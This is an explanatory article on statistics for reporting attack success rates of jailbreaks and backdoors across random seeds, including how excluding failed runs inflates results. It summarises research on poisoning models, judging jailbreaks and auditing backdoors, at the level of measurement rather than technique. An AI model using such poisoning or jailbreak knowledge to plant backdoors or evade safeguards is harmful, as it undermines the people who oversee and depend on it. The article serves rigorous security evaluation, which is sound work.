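# Reporting attack success rates across random seeds when some runs fail

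## What is an attack success rate, and what does a random seed change?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts against an AI system that succeed. Security researchers use it to compare attacks, test defences and rank models by robustness. Many published figures concern jailbreaks or backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that a model would normally refuse to give. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model, often through its training data, and that a chosen trigger in the input sets off. Training a model starts from random numbers, as do many searches for a jailbreak, so researchers often run the same attack several times with different random seeds, which change those numbers, and report one rate for all the runs. When a few runs fail outright, the reported rate depends heavily on how researchers handle those runs.

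### Successes over trials

The arithmetic is a single division:

ASR = successful trials ÷ trials counted

A trial is one scored attempt, usually one test prompt with a yes-or-no outcome. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and shows that researchers still have to choose how to define the numerator and the denominator.

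The numerator of the rate depends on a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether each answer counts as a success. Judges have no agreed standard to apply. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons could not always reproduce published jailbreak results, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a standard. Some studies count a success when the model fails to refuse explicitly, some when it makes a substantive attempt at an answer, and others only when the answer fulfils the harmful purpose of the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labellers grade answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance) and counts 3 (partial compliance, with caveats or incomplete instructions) and above as harmful. A threshold of 4 would have given a lower rate from the same answers.

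The judge matters as much as the threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% against the model Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge and 64% under a judge built on ChatGPT. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same switch moved the rate from 40% to 36%, so the two models changed places. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Then

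expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

The judge that Maple and colleagues chose wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe on a human-labelled sample and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, a system that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 37.9%. But the benchmark measured an unsafe rate of only 18.65% under attack, so the sample's error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also finds that automated judges overstate success. However, its labellers saw only answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it provides evidence about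 false alarms but little about misses.

Researchers also choose how many answers go into one trial. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The experimenters judged one answer per prompt for the 31% method, but for the 89% method they drew 392 answers per prompt and judged the most promising one. This is close to measuring whether any of the 392 succeeded. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use a stricter rule and count a success only if the judge returns the same harmful verdict several times in a row. In their tests, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points.

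The denominator gets less attention, and papers define it differently. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors that push every triggered input towards one target label, and it counts only inputs that do not already belong under that label. This seems reasonable, since an input that belongs there would look like a success even without an attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) goes further and counts only inputs that the backdoored model gets right before the trigger is added, so that ordinary errors do not pass for successes. The test set in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) has 116 prompts, but the ASR uses only 60 because the other 56 already carry the attack's target label. Sixty successes therefore give an ASR of 100%, but would give 52% if the full set were counted. Lelle also counts an answer as a success for the attack if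 the scoring program cannot read it, because a security filter with garbled output has failed to raise the alarm. Maple and colleagues replace any invalid or incomplete attack prompt with a valid one from a different attack in the same category, so the faulty prompt never enters the count.

Most of these rules have a decent reason, but they also change what the number means. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a number is meant to estimate the *estimand*, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are worth comparing only when their estimands are comparable. The exclusions so far concern single trials, whereas leaving out a failed run removes all of its trials.

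### What a seed can control

A computer generates "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Changing the seed changes the sequence and whatever depends on it, which in research on attacks can be any of several quite different things.

In backdoor research, a seed often changes the training of the model itself. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, using three seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. Each seed at this level requires a whole training run, which partly explains why studies use so few. Lelle trains much smaller add-ons to an existing model, and one seed sets which examples the attacker poisons, the initial weights and the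 order of the training data, so the spread between seeds cannot be traced to any one of these. That spread can be large. In one setting the mean ASR over three seeds was 72.8% with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, while in another it was 91.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Lelle's earlier pass, with one seed per setting, had shown a jump from 1.7% to 100% between two neighbouring settings, but one seed per setting was not enough to tell whether the jump was real or whether chance had obscured a gradual rise. Runs with three seeds at the settings in between showed a gradual rise.

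With jailbreaks, the seed more often controls the search for a prompt that works, while the model under attack stays the same. Monteuuis and colleagues repeated such searches with five seeds. The highest and lowest ASR differed by at most 20 percentage points for most combinations of attack, model and judge, but by 50 points for one. The 50-point gap warrants some caution because the test set had ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points.

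Even with a finished attack and a fixed model, the answers can vary. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, with no attack applied, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict varied across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed for 18% to 28% of requests. At the highest temperature, the verdict changed between seeds for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so the seed should make no difference, but the verdict still changed for 4.9% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

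The judge can also be random. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten answers, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, where the judge calls a borderline answer harmful half the time. The ASR for the same ten answers can then range from 70%, if the judge calls none of the borderline answers harmful, to 100%, if it calls all three harmful. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, judging the answers again did not change the rate.

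By comparison, this re-scoring may not matter much in some set-ups. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a jailbreak benchmark, with measurements from 2024, in which the remaining randomness in evaluation changed the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points. This is compatible with the swings of 20 points and more in Monteuuis and colleagues' tests, because a new search produces new attack prompts and a repeated evaluation does not. A sentence such as "we used five seeds" is therefore close to meaningless unless the authors also report what the seeds controlled.

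Last comes the draw of test prompts. A seed may pick 100 prompts out of a larger collection, or the researchers may use a fixed list, in which case no seed touches it. Chance enters either way, because another list of equally good prompts would have given a somewhat different rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *data noise* from *prediction noise*, which comes from getting different answers to the same question. The two add up:

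total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance is the variance across questions of the model's average score on each question. Prediction variance is the variance among repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. Wang also counts variation between training seeds as prediction noise. In his example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Both models give the same answers every time, so prediction noise is zero. But the number of questions the first model gets right would vary between such sets of 100 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a lead of two questions is well within the noise. Running more seeds on the same 100 questions would not reveal this variation.

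### Runs, failed runs and confidence intervals

A run is one execution of the whole attack procedure under one seed, from training or search through testing. It usually contains many trials. For example, testing one trained backdoor on 100 prompts gives 100 trials but only one run. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against confusing the two, since collecting several answers within one run does not repeat the procedure.

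A failed run is a planned run that did not yield a working attack, whatever the cause. Some failed runs crash. Others finish normally and have nothing to show for it. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, report a backdoor attack on image classifiers that succeeded 92.2% of the time on one dataset and 0.565% of the time on another, with the same share of poisoned data. The second model still classified 88.1% of ordinary images correctly. Its training had worked and the attack had not. (The dataset differed there, and not only the seed, but a bad seed can leave the same picture.)

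A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses its uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion such as an ASR, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which is calculated from only the number of successes and the number of trials.

"Repeated the whole study" could mean using the same prompts or new ones. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this choice for ordinary benchmarks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions the benchmark contains. Two models can therefore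 differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For an attack with several seeds, repeating the study could also mean either keeping the trained attacks or training new ones.

### Five seeds, 500 trials

The following example is invented. A team trains an attack with five different seeds and tests each result on the same 100 prompts.

| Seed | Successes out of 100 | What happened in training |
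|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | produced a working attack |
| 2 | 84 | produced a working attack |
| 3 | 78 | produced a working attack |
| 4 | 0 | diverged |
| 5 | 3 | ended without a working attack |

Training diverges when the model's error grows out of control instead of shrinking, leaving the model useless. The seed 5 run did not diverge. Its three successes do not necessarily mean that the attack partly worked, because a model that Lelle trained with no poisoned examples still had an ASR of 1.7%, or one prompt in 60.

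The team can now report either of two rates. The *all-seed ASR* divides the successes by all planned trials, failed runs included:

(90 + 84 + 78 + 0 + 3) ÷ 500 = 255 ÷ 500 = 51%

The *usable-seed ASR* keeps only the usable seeds, meaning those whose runs passed the team's own test for having worked. Here these are seeds 1, 2 and 3:

(90 + 84 + 78) ÷ 300 = 252 ÷ 300 = 84%

Both calculations are correct and use the same five runs. Which result should be reported, and how uncertain is it?

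## How often do seeds fail, and what do papers do with them?

In the invented example, two of the five seeds fail. Failure rates can be this high in practice. When some researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the seed, about half of their runs failed. These figures come from ordinary training rather than attacks, but they are relevant to backdoors because planting one usually involves training a model.

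### Failure rates under identical settings

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine small language models with identical settings on the same text, and five were usable. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was between 19.00 and 19.65 for the usable models and between 21.6 and 39.5 for the other four. Those four failed in different ways. In one, the signals inside the early layers shrank to almost a single dimension, and in another the middle layers used far more dimensions than in any usable model. A run can also look healthy partway through training and be useless at the end, so Oskin checked every finished model's internal signals as well as its perplexity. Oskin left failed runs unrepaired because measuring the failure rate was one of the study's aims.

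That rate depended heavily on the training recipe. Oskin also tried adding a penalty to the training objective, or a fixed rotation of the signals inside the network:

| Training recipe | Seeds trained | Usable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9 | 5 |
| Penalty that pulls every layer towards the output | 15 | 6 |
| Penalty that keeps the early layers away from the output | 8 | 2 |
| Dense rotation | 8 | 7 |
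| Sparse rotation | 9 | 9 |

Of the 15 runs in the second row, only eight finished training, and two of those eight were unusable. With so few runs, the failure rates are uncertain. Four failures in nine runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 73%. Even the difference between ordinary training and the sparse rotation could be due to chance. If the recipe made no difference, all four failures would still occur in the same group of nine about 8% of the time.

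A second paper, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), reports eight seeds, of which five converged and three failed. These are almost certainly runs from the earlier paper, so they add no independent evidence about the failure rate. The five converged models have the same perplexity range and mean (19.17) in both papers, and the failures also span the same range. If the runs are the same, one failed run dropped out of the count between August and September, and the usable share rose from 56% to 63% without any new training. The missing run may have been the worst one, because the August failures include a model that scored 0.00 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the lowest score in the September table is 0.152.

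Other teams have found much lower rates. Oskin cites a measurement in which about one run in ten diverged during the first 5% of training, for a model of the same size trained on the same text. The rate over full training could be higher. Oskin also cites a study with a more carefully tuned recipe, in which roughly one run in 25 was an outlier on average, but about one in five at one model size.

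High failure rates also occur outside language models. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action so that a program can plan ahead. They tested them on a simulated moon landing. In five of eight runs with identical code, the planner's scores collapsed late in training. In another set of runs, three of the six models trained only on human demonstrations collapsed. But when they used the same eight seeds for a second task, Reacher, no run collapsed. One seed's run collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. So it makes little sense to call a seed good or bad in itself, and publishing the seed does not guarantee that someone else will get the same result.

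The collapse was also hard to notice without testing the planner, because the models' prediction error on held-out data kept falling while the planner got worse. An earlier version of the paper had proposed a warning sign based on its correlation of −0.71 with the planner's score in a single run. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim.

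Researchers had met the same problem years earlier with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Users normally *fine-tune* BERT, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) call a run failed if the final model does no better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, that guess is right 53% of the time. The standard recipe averaged 50.9% over 25 seeds, although its best seed reached 67.5%.

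Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to problems early in training. Training for longer and making a small correction to the optimiser raised the average to 67.3%. They also cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, and many more runs failed. When they trained on these smaller datasets for as many steps as on the full ones, only one of 75 runs failed. The failure rate therefore depends on the combination of model, dataset and training recipe, so a research team can't assume a standard rate for its own attack.

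Definitions of failure also differ. Mosbach and colleagues compare each model with a trivial guess, Oskin looks at perplexity and internal signals, and Smolyanskiy and Shock look for a drop in the planner's score. More of the same runs would count as failures under a stricter test.

### Reporting only the best runs

One response to unreliable training is to run several seeds and report the best. According to Mosbach and colleagues, BERT's developers restarted fine-tuning several times on small datasets and kept the model that did best on the development set, examples reserved for choosing between models.

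Whether a paper reports the best seed or the average can change which method looks better. On the dataset with the 53% baseline, Mosbach and colleagues compared their recipe with an earlier remedy called Mixout. Mixout's best seed scored higher (74.4% against 71.1%), but its average over 25 seeds was lower (65.3% against 67.3%). Mixout might be a reasonable choice for someone who can run 25 seeds and keep the best model, but not for someone who can run only one.

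The practice caused more concern in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough in a statistical test to appear to come from different distributions. They also wrote that it was "not uncommon" for papers to select the top few runs from a larger set. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) adds that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. With so few runs, picking the best ones can easily produce an apparent improvement.

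Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe a case where the scoring rule reversed a comparison. Some researchers had reported the maximum score during training, or the maximum across several runs, instead of the final score. The developers of the CURL algorithm used a similar rule, and CURL appeared to beat a rival algorithm, DER, on 26 Atari games. Agarwal and colleagues then trained each algorithm 100 times. When they scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published result, and their runs strongly favoured DER.

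They also found that the usual summary, the median score across games, becomes reasonably stable only after roughly 50 to 100 runs. Hardly anyone has the computing power for that many. They estimate that even five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

Reporting the best run is less of a problem when the authors say so. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained models whose calculations they could extract as readable code. Their main table has a label stating that it shows selected best models, "not averages across seeds". For one counting task the table gives an accuracy of 97.45%, and the text adds that accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across seeds. A reader who copies only the figure from the table would badly misjudge what a typical run achieves. (An attacker who can keep the best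 of several attempts is in a different position, since for such an attacker the best run may be the relevant one.)

### What papers on attacks report

Listing every run is the most informative approach. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, does this for three runs that tested whether attacks become less varied as one model learns to attack another. By the end of training, the attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. Their success rate on the first try, against the original defender, had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. The loss of variety was almost the same for every seed, but the gain in success differed by up to 23 points. With only three runs, listing them takes no more space than a mean and a standard deviation.

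Tava also decided before training what to do with a failed run. The rule would stop a run in any of these cases:

- More than 20% of its attacks were invalid in each of the last three training attempts.
- Its success rate within eight tries had once reached 50% but was 10% or lower at each of the last four checks.
- It had skipped six training attempts in a row because they gave it nothing to learn from.

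A stopped run would have counted against the hypothesis that variety falls, and Tava would have kept it in the results without running a replacement. No run triggered the rule. Zero failures in three runs is weak evidence that the method is reliable, since the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 56%. The rule still prevents a researcher from deciding that a run was "broken" after seeing a disappointing result, but it did not remove every such choice. Tava ended training after looking at intermediate results, partly for budget reasons, and so calls the reported confidence intervals nominal.

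Many papers give only an average and some measure of spread. One example is the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which trained 72 models, with three seeds per setting. The researchers used four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They repeated the two smallest sizes with half and double the usual amount of training data. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's answers on 300 text excerpts, which is a continuous measure rather than an ASR. The charts in a 2025 summary by Anthropic, which took part in the research, show a line for each setting and a shaded band for the spread across its three runs, but not the individual runs.

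Anthropic concludes that 250 documents reliably produced a backdoor at every model size and that 100 did not. The effect is large and similar across sizes, so showing each run's curve would probably not change the conclusion. But three seeds per setting are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in ten failed, all three runs in a setting would still succeed 73% of the time.

An average with a standard deviation can also hide failures. In the invented example, three attacks work well and two fail, which gives a mean ASR of 51% and a standard deviation of 45 points across the five seeds. Five seeds with rates of 99%, 93%, 51%, 9% and 3% would give the same two figures after rounding, though two of those attacks work almost perfectly, one works about half the time and two fail.

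A method can also have a small standard deviation and still perform badly. In Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, the standard BERT recipe had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 7.9 for Mixout, but its average score was below that of the trivial guess.

Some researchers average only the usable seeds and say so. The clearest example here is Oskin's work, which is not about attacks but uses a format that would suit them. Oskin averages over the converged runs, reports the others as failures, and treats the share of seeds that converged as a separate result. For the invented example, this would mean reporting an ASR of 84% over three usable seeds and stating that two of the five seeds failed. A reader could then count the failed seeds as zeros and get 252 ÷ 500 = 50.4%, which is close to the actual all-seed ASR of 51%. Without the number of failed seeds, the reader could not tell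 that 84% overstates what a new run is likely to achieve.

The September paper goes further and lists the three failed models next to the five converged ones. Oskin did this because the paper studies how easily a person can read what each part of a model does, and the failed models looked more readable. They scored between 40.7 and 49.2 on one measure, while the converged models scored between 33.6 and 38.4, so including the failed models without comment would have inflated the average. Oskin therefore decided which models to exclude from their general quality alone, before calculating any readability score.

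This separation is difficult in research on attacks because the natural test of whether an attack "worked" is its success rate, which is often also the result the paper reports.

### A poisoning audit with a success threshold

Some studies use a minimum ASR to decide which models count. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, test an audit for poisoned models. The attacker tampers with the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts chosen text when it handles one type of task. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original to detect whether it was poisoned, and for which task. Sun and colleagues define the ASR as the share of answers on that task that contain the chosen text. They estimate it from 90 answers and call an attack successful if the rate is at least 60%.

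In one experiment they trained 72 poisoned models by updating all parameters. The models differed in the target task, the kind of text inserted, the number of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the seed. Only 16 reached an ASR of 60%. The audit identified the correct task for 15 of these 16 and never identified a wrong one. It raised no false alarms on 18 clean models trained the same way.

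The audit caught 15 of the 16 models in which the attack worked, an impressive result on a sensible measure. Based on that result alone, the share of all 72 poisoned models that it caught could be anywhere from 21% (15 of 72) to 99% (71 of 72).

All 16 successful attacks used the higher learning rate, which explains at least part of the difference between them and the other 56 models, so those 56 shouldn't be counted as failed seeds. The success rate of 16 out of 72 combines different settings, so it is a poor guide to how often a new seed would fail under any one of them.

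The main experiment in the same paper shows how much the threshold can matter. It covers 108 poisoned models, each with a different combination of settings and all with the same training seed. Here Sun and colleagues report results for the weak attacks as well:

| Poisoned models counted | Audit names the correct task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of at least 60% | 45 of 53 | 85% |
| ASR below 60% | 11 of 55 | 20% |
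| All | 56 of 108 | 52% |

Some of this gap follows from the design. The audit raises an alarm when the same new piece of text appears in at least 60% of a model's answers, and Sun and colleagues deliberately used the same figure as their threshold for a successful attack. If the attacker's text is always the same and contains a word that neither the original model nor the prompts use, any successful attack will also set off the alarm, provided that the audit examines the right task. These conditions held for 35 of the 53 successful attacks, and the alarm caught all 35. The success threshold therefore selects models by nearly the same quantity that the audit measures, so a high detection rate among those models is less surprising.

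The group of successful attacks can also change when the test changes. Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions in their test prompts without changing the 108 models, and the number of successful attacks fell to 36. The audit found the correct task for 25 of these, or 69%. This is hard to compare with the earlier 85% because the two percentages describe different groups of models. The results for all 108 models avoid this problem. In the same round of testing, the audit identified 34 with the new wording and 55 with the original wording.

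Someone building a benchmark for backdoor detectors could apply such a threshold before releasing the models. Researchers using the benchmark would then see only successful attacks, and could not calculate the other two rows of the table for their own detectors.

### How common is it to leave out failed seeds?

Nobody knows how many papers on attacks leave out failed seeds, and a few examples are not enough to estimate it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety evaluations of language models rarely report uncertainty, but this is their judgement of the field, not a count. They also point to evaluations that used between 40 and 159 prompts from larger datasets, and say that researchers often explain the selection poorly or not at all. This criticism is about prompts, and the reporting of seeds may be better or worse.

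Counting how often teams drop failed seeds would be difficult even for someone who read every paper. If a team runs five seeds and drops the two that failed without reporting it, its paper looks like one from a team that ran three seeds with no failures. To tell them apart, a reader would need a plan written before the experiment, like Tava's, or a complete log of the runs.

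## What happens to the result when failed seeds are left out?

In the invented example, leaving out seeds 4 and 5 raises the ASR from 51% to 84%.

### The effect on the rate

Suppose a team runs k seeds with n trials each, and u of the seeds are usable. The usable seeds produce S successes in total and the failed seeds produce F. The all-seed ASR is (S + F) ÷ kn, which splits into two parts:

all-seed ASR = (u ÷ k) × (S ÷ un) + ((k − u) ÷ k) × (F ÷ (k − u)n)

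Here S ÷ un is the usable-seed ASR and F ÷ (k − u)n is the ASR of the failed seeds. If c stands for u ÷ k, the share of seeds that are usable, then

all-seed ASR = c × usable-seed ASR + (1 − c) × ASR of failed seeds

In the example, c is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the failed seeds had 3 successes in 200 trials, or 1.5%. This gives

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 1.5% = 50.4% + 0.6% = 51%

The failed seeds contribute almost nothing to the total. If they had scored exactly zero, the last term would be zero and the usable-seed ASR would equal the all-seed ASR divided by c. So leaving out failed seeds that score near zero inflates the reported ASR by a factor of about 1/c. In the example, 1/c is 1.67, and the actual ratio of 84% to 51% is 1.65.

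With one failure in ten seeds, the factor is only 1.11. It would be 1.8 at the failure rate Oskin found for ordinary training (four models in nine), and 4 for Oskin's least reliable recipe, which produced two usable models out of eight. At that last failure rate, an attack could have an all-seed ASR of 20% and a usable-seed ASR of 80%.

The inflation is smaller when failed seeds score well above zero, which can happen with jailbreaks. A failed search for a jailbreak still produces a prompt, and the model may answer it anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that succeeded 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Many of those prompts were not really harmful. If the two failed seeds in the example had scored 31%, the all-seed ASR would be 62.8%, and leaving them out would inflate it by a factor of 1.34.

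The formula assumes that every seed has the same number of trials. If the numbers differ, c has to be the usable seeds' share of the trials, and pooling the trials can inflate the result even when a team leaves nothing out. Suppose the team stopped testing seeds 4 and 5 after 20 prompts each, with no successes. Pooling all the trials would give 252 ÷ 340, or 74%, although two of the five seeds failed. Averaging the five seeds' rates avoids this inflation and gives 50.4%.

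### Reversed rankings

A constant inflation factor would do little harm to comparisons, since every attack would gain in the same proportion. But some attacks fail more often than others. Suppose attack A scores 95% on four of its ten seeds and zero on the other six, while attack B scores 60% on all ten:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable seeds | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Usable-seed ASR | 95% | 60% |
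| All-seed ASR | 38% | 60% |

A leads B by 35 points on the usable seeds but trails by 22 points when all seeds are counted. A would lead on all seeds only if more than 63% of its seeds were usable (60 ÷ 95). With seven usable seeds, it would score 66.5% and beat B.

If failed seeds count as zero, leaving them out can change the ranking of the two attacks only when one attack has a larger share of usable seeds than the other. A comparison of attacks should measure this difference in reliability, among other things, but leaving out the failed seeds removes it from the result.

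This problem can also arise across papers, such as when a reader compares one team's usable-seed ASR with another team's all-seed ASR, because the two estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients survive two years than three, so the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing. Testing more patients or running a significance test would not fix this.

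### Choosing seeds by their success rate

The effect described so far depends on how many seeds really failed. A team that uses the attack success rate (ASR) itself to decide which seeds are "usable" can also count seeds as failed when they didn't really fail.

Suppose an attack's seeds have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the true average is 50%. The team calls a seed usable if its ASR is at least 60%. The usable seeds average 80%, and the team reports that figure. The seeds it dropped averaged 30%, and many of them worked fairly often. With a threshold of 80%, the team would report an ASR of 90% for the same attack.

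Under such a rule, no attack can have a usable-seed ASR below the threshold. If an attack's seeds are spread evenly from 0 to 70% ASR, their average is 35%, but the team would report 65%, the average of the seeds above 60%. The statement "usable seeds had an ASR above 60%" is therefore true of every attack with at least one usable seed, so it provides no evidence about how good the attack is.

Leaving out seeds that score below 60% can inflate the rate even when the seeds do not differ. Suppose every seed has a true success rate of 50% and the team tests each on ten prompts. About 38% of the seeds will get six or more successes by luck, and these seeds will average 66%. With 100 prompts per seed, only about 3% would reach 60%, so luck matters much less in a larger test.

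Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how large this kind of error can be in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, a study of safety filters for video generators, where the same prompt gives a different video for each seed. Scoring a prompt on the same seed used to choose it made a success rate of 7.5% per video look like 46.7%. The lead over a baseline was 35 points on that seed but about 7 points on new seeds. Cao and colleagues chose among prompts rather than discarding failed runs, but luck inflates both results in the same way, because researchers report a result that they kept for being high.

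*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separating the evaluation that guides an attack from the one that produces the final result, and saving the scores that led researchers to stop a search or select an answer. For seeds, the separation would mean using one set of prompts to decide which seeds are usable and a second set to measure their ASR. In the example with ten prompts and identical seeds, the average on a second set would fall back to about 50%.

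Testing on fresh prompts removes only the effect of luck, though. In the example with seeds spread from 0 to 100%, the selected seeds really are better than the others, so they would average about 80% again on any new set of prompts. Getting back to 50% requires counting the other seeds. If failed seeds are identified by a test that does not use the ASR, such as whether the model can still do its ordinary work, the result is still an ASR for usable seeds only, but it can be low because the definition of failure does not exclude seeds for having a low ASR.

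### Less apparent variation

Leaving out failed seeds also makes an attack look more consistent. In the running example, the standard deviation is 45 points across all five seeds but only 6 points across the three usable ones, which scored 90%, 84% and 78%. A reader who saw "84% ± 6" would probably expect the next run to score near 84%, and would be badly wrong about two times in five.

The effect is even more extreme for attack A, the less reliable of the two attacks, which looks perfectly repeatable when its failed seeds are left out. Its four usable seeds all scored 95%, so their standard deviation is zero, while the standard deviation across all ten seeds is 49 points.

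The smaller standard deviation makes the inflated average harder to notice. Readers who see a large standard deviation may ask what went wrong in some of the runs, but they have less reason to ask when it is small. It can also mislead the researchers themselves, who may wrongly conclude from a standard deviation of 6 points that two or three seeds are enough for their next experiment.

### Two estimands

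None of this makes the usable-seed ASR a wrong number. The two rates are estimates of different quantities:

- The all-seed ASR estimates the chance that a random trial succeeds when someone runs the whole procedure once with a new seed.
- The usable-seed ASR estimates the chance that a random trial succeeds, given that the run produced a working attack.

Someone who wants to know what a single attempt at the attack is likely to achieve needs the all-seed figure, 51% in the example. The 84% figure is more useful to someone who has found a backdoored model and confirmed that the backdoor works, because that model can't be one of the failed runs.

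The data do not support reading the 84% as the ASR that the attack would have if somebody fixed the training so that every seed worked. Seeds 4 and 5 might produce only weak attacks after the fix, or the fix might weaken the other three. When Mosbach and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning of BERT, the new average was almost as high as the best seed under the old recipe, so the seeds that had failed must have done well. But they had to run the new recipe to find this out.

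Drug regulators make the same distinctions. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US medicines regulator, is about events after the start of treatment that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another or die. The guidance asks researchers to decide before the trial how each kind of event enters the estimand, and describes several strategies. Three of them have close counterparts here:

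| Strategy | In a drug trial | For a failed seed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not the event happened | Test the model anyway and count what it scores |
| Composite variable | Treat the event itself as a bad outcome | Count every trial of the run as unsuccessful |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event | Study only seeds that give a working attack |

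An all-seed ASR can combine the first two. Seed 5 finished training, so the team can test it like any other and count its three successes. Seed 4 diverged, and if the model could not produce an answer at all, there would be nothing to test. In a drug trial, the treatment-policy strategy breaks down in the same way when a patient dies, because later measurements do not exist. The composite strategy still works, and for a trial with a yes-or-no outcome the FDA describes such an event as simply "another mode of failure". Under this strategy, the zero for seed 4 is a result. (A run lost to a power cut is a different matter, since it says little about the attack.)

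The FDA also considers it inappropriate to summarise a potentially life-saving treatment only by averaging some measure among the survivors. The usable-seed ASR is the same kind of average if a paper reports it without also reporting the failed seeds.

### Intention-to-treat

Medical researchers have studied the effects of such exclusions much more than attack researchers have. In a randomised trial, chance decides whether each patient gets a new treatment or the alternative, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. Some patients then never take a dose, or stop early. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, defines an *intention-to-treat* analysis as one that includes all randomised patients and keeps each in their assigned group. A *modified intention-to-treat* analysis leaves some patients out, often those who never received any treatment.

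Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses of a trial differ in what they count, just as the two ASRs do. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* describes how to restore patients whom a trial left out. For an intention-to-treat analysis, the reviewer adds them to the denominator and any events among them to the numerator. A per-protocol analysis covers only patients who followed the plan and leaves the excluded patients out of both.

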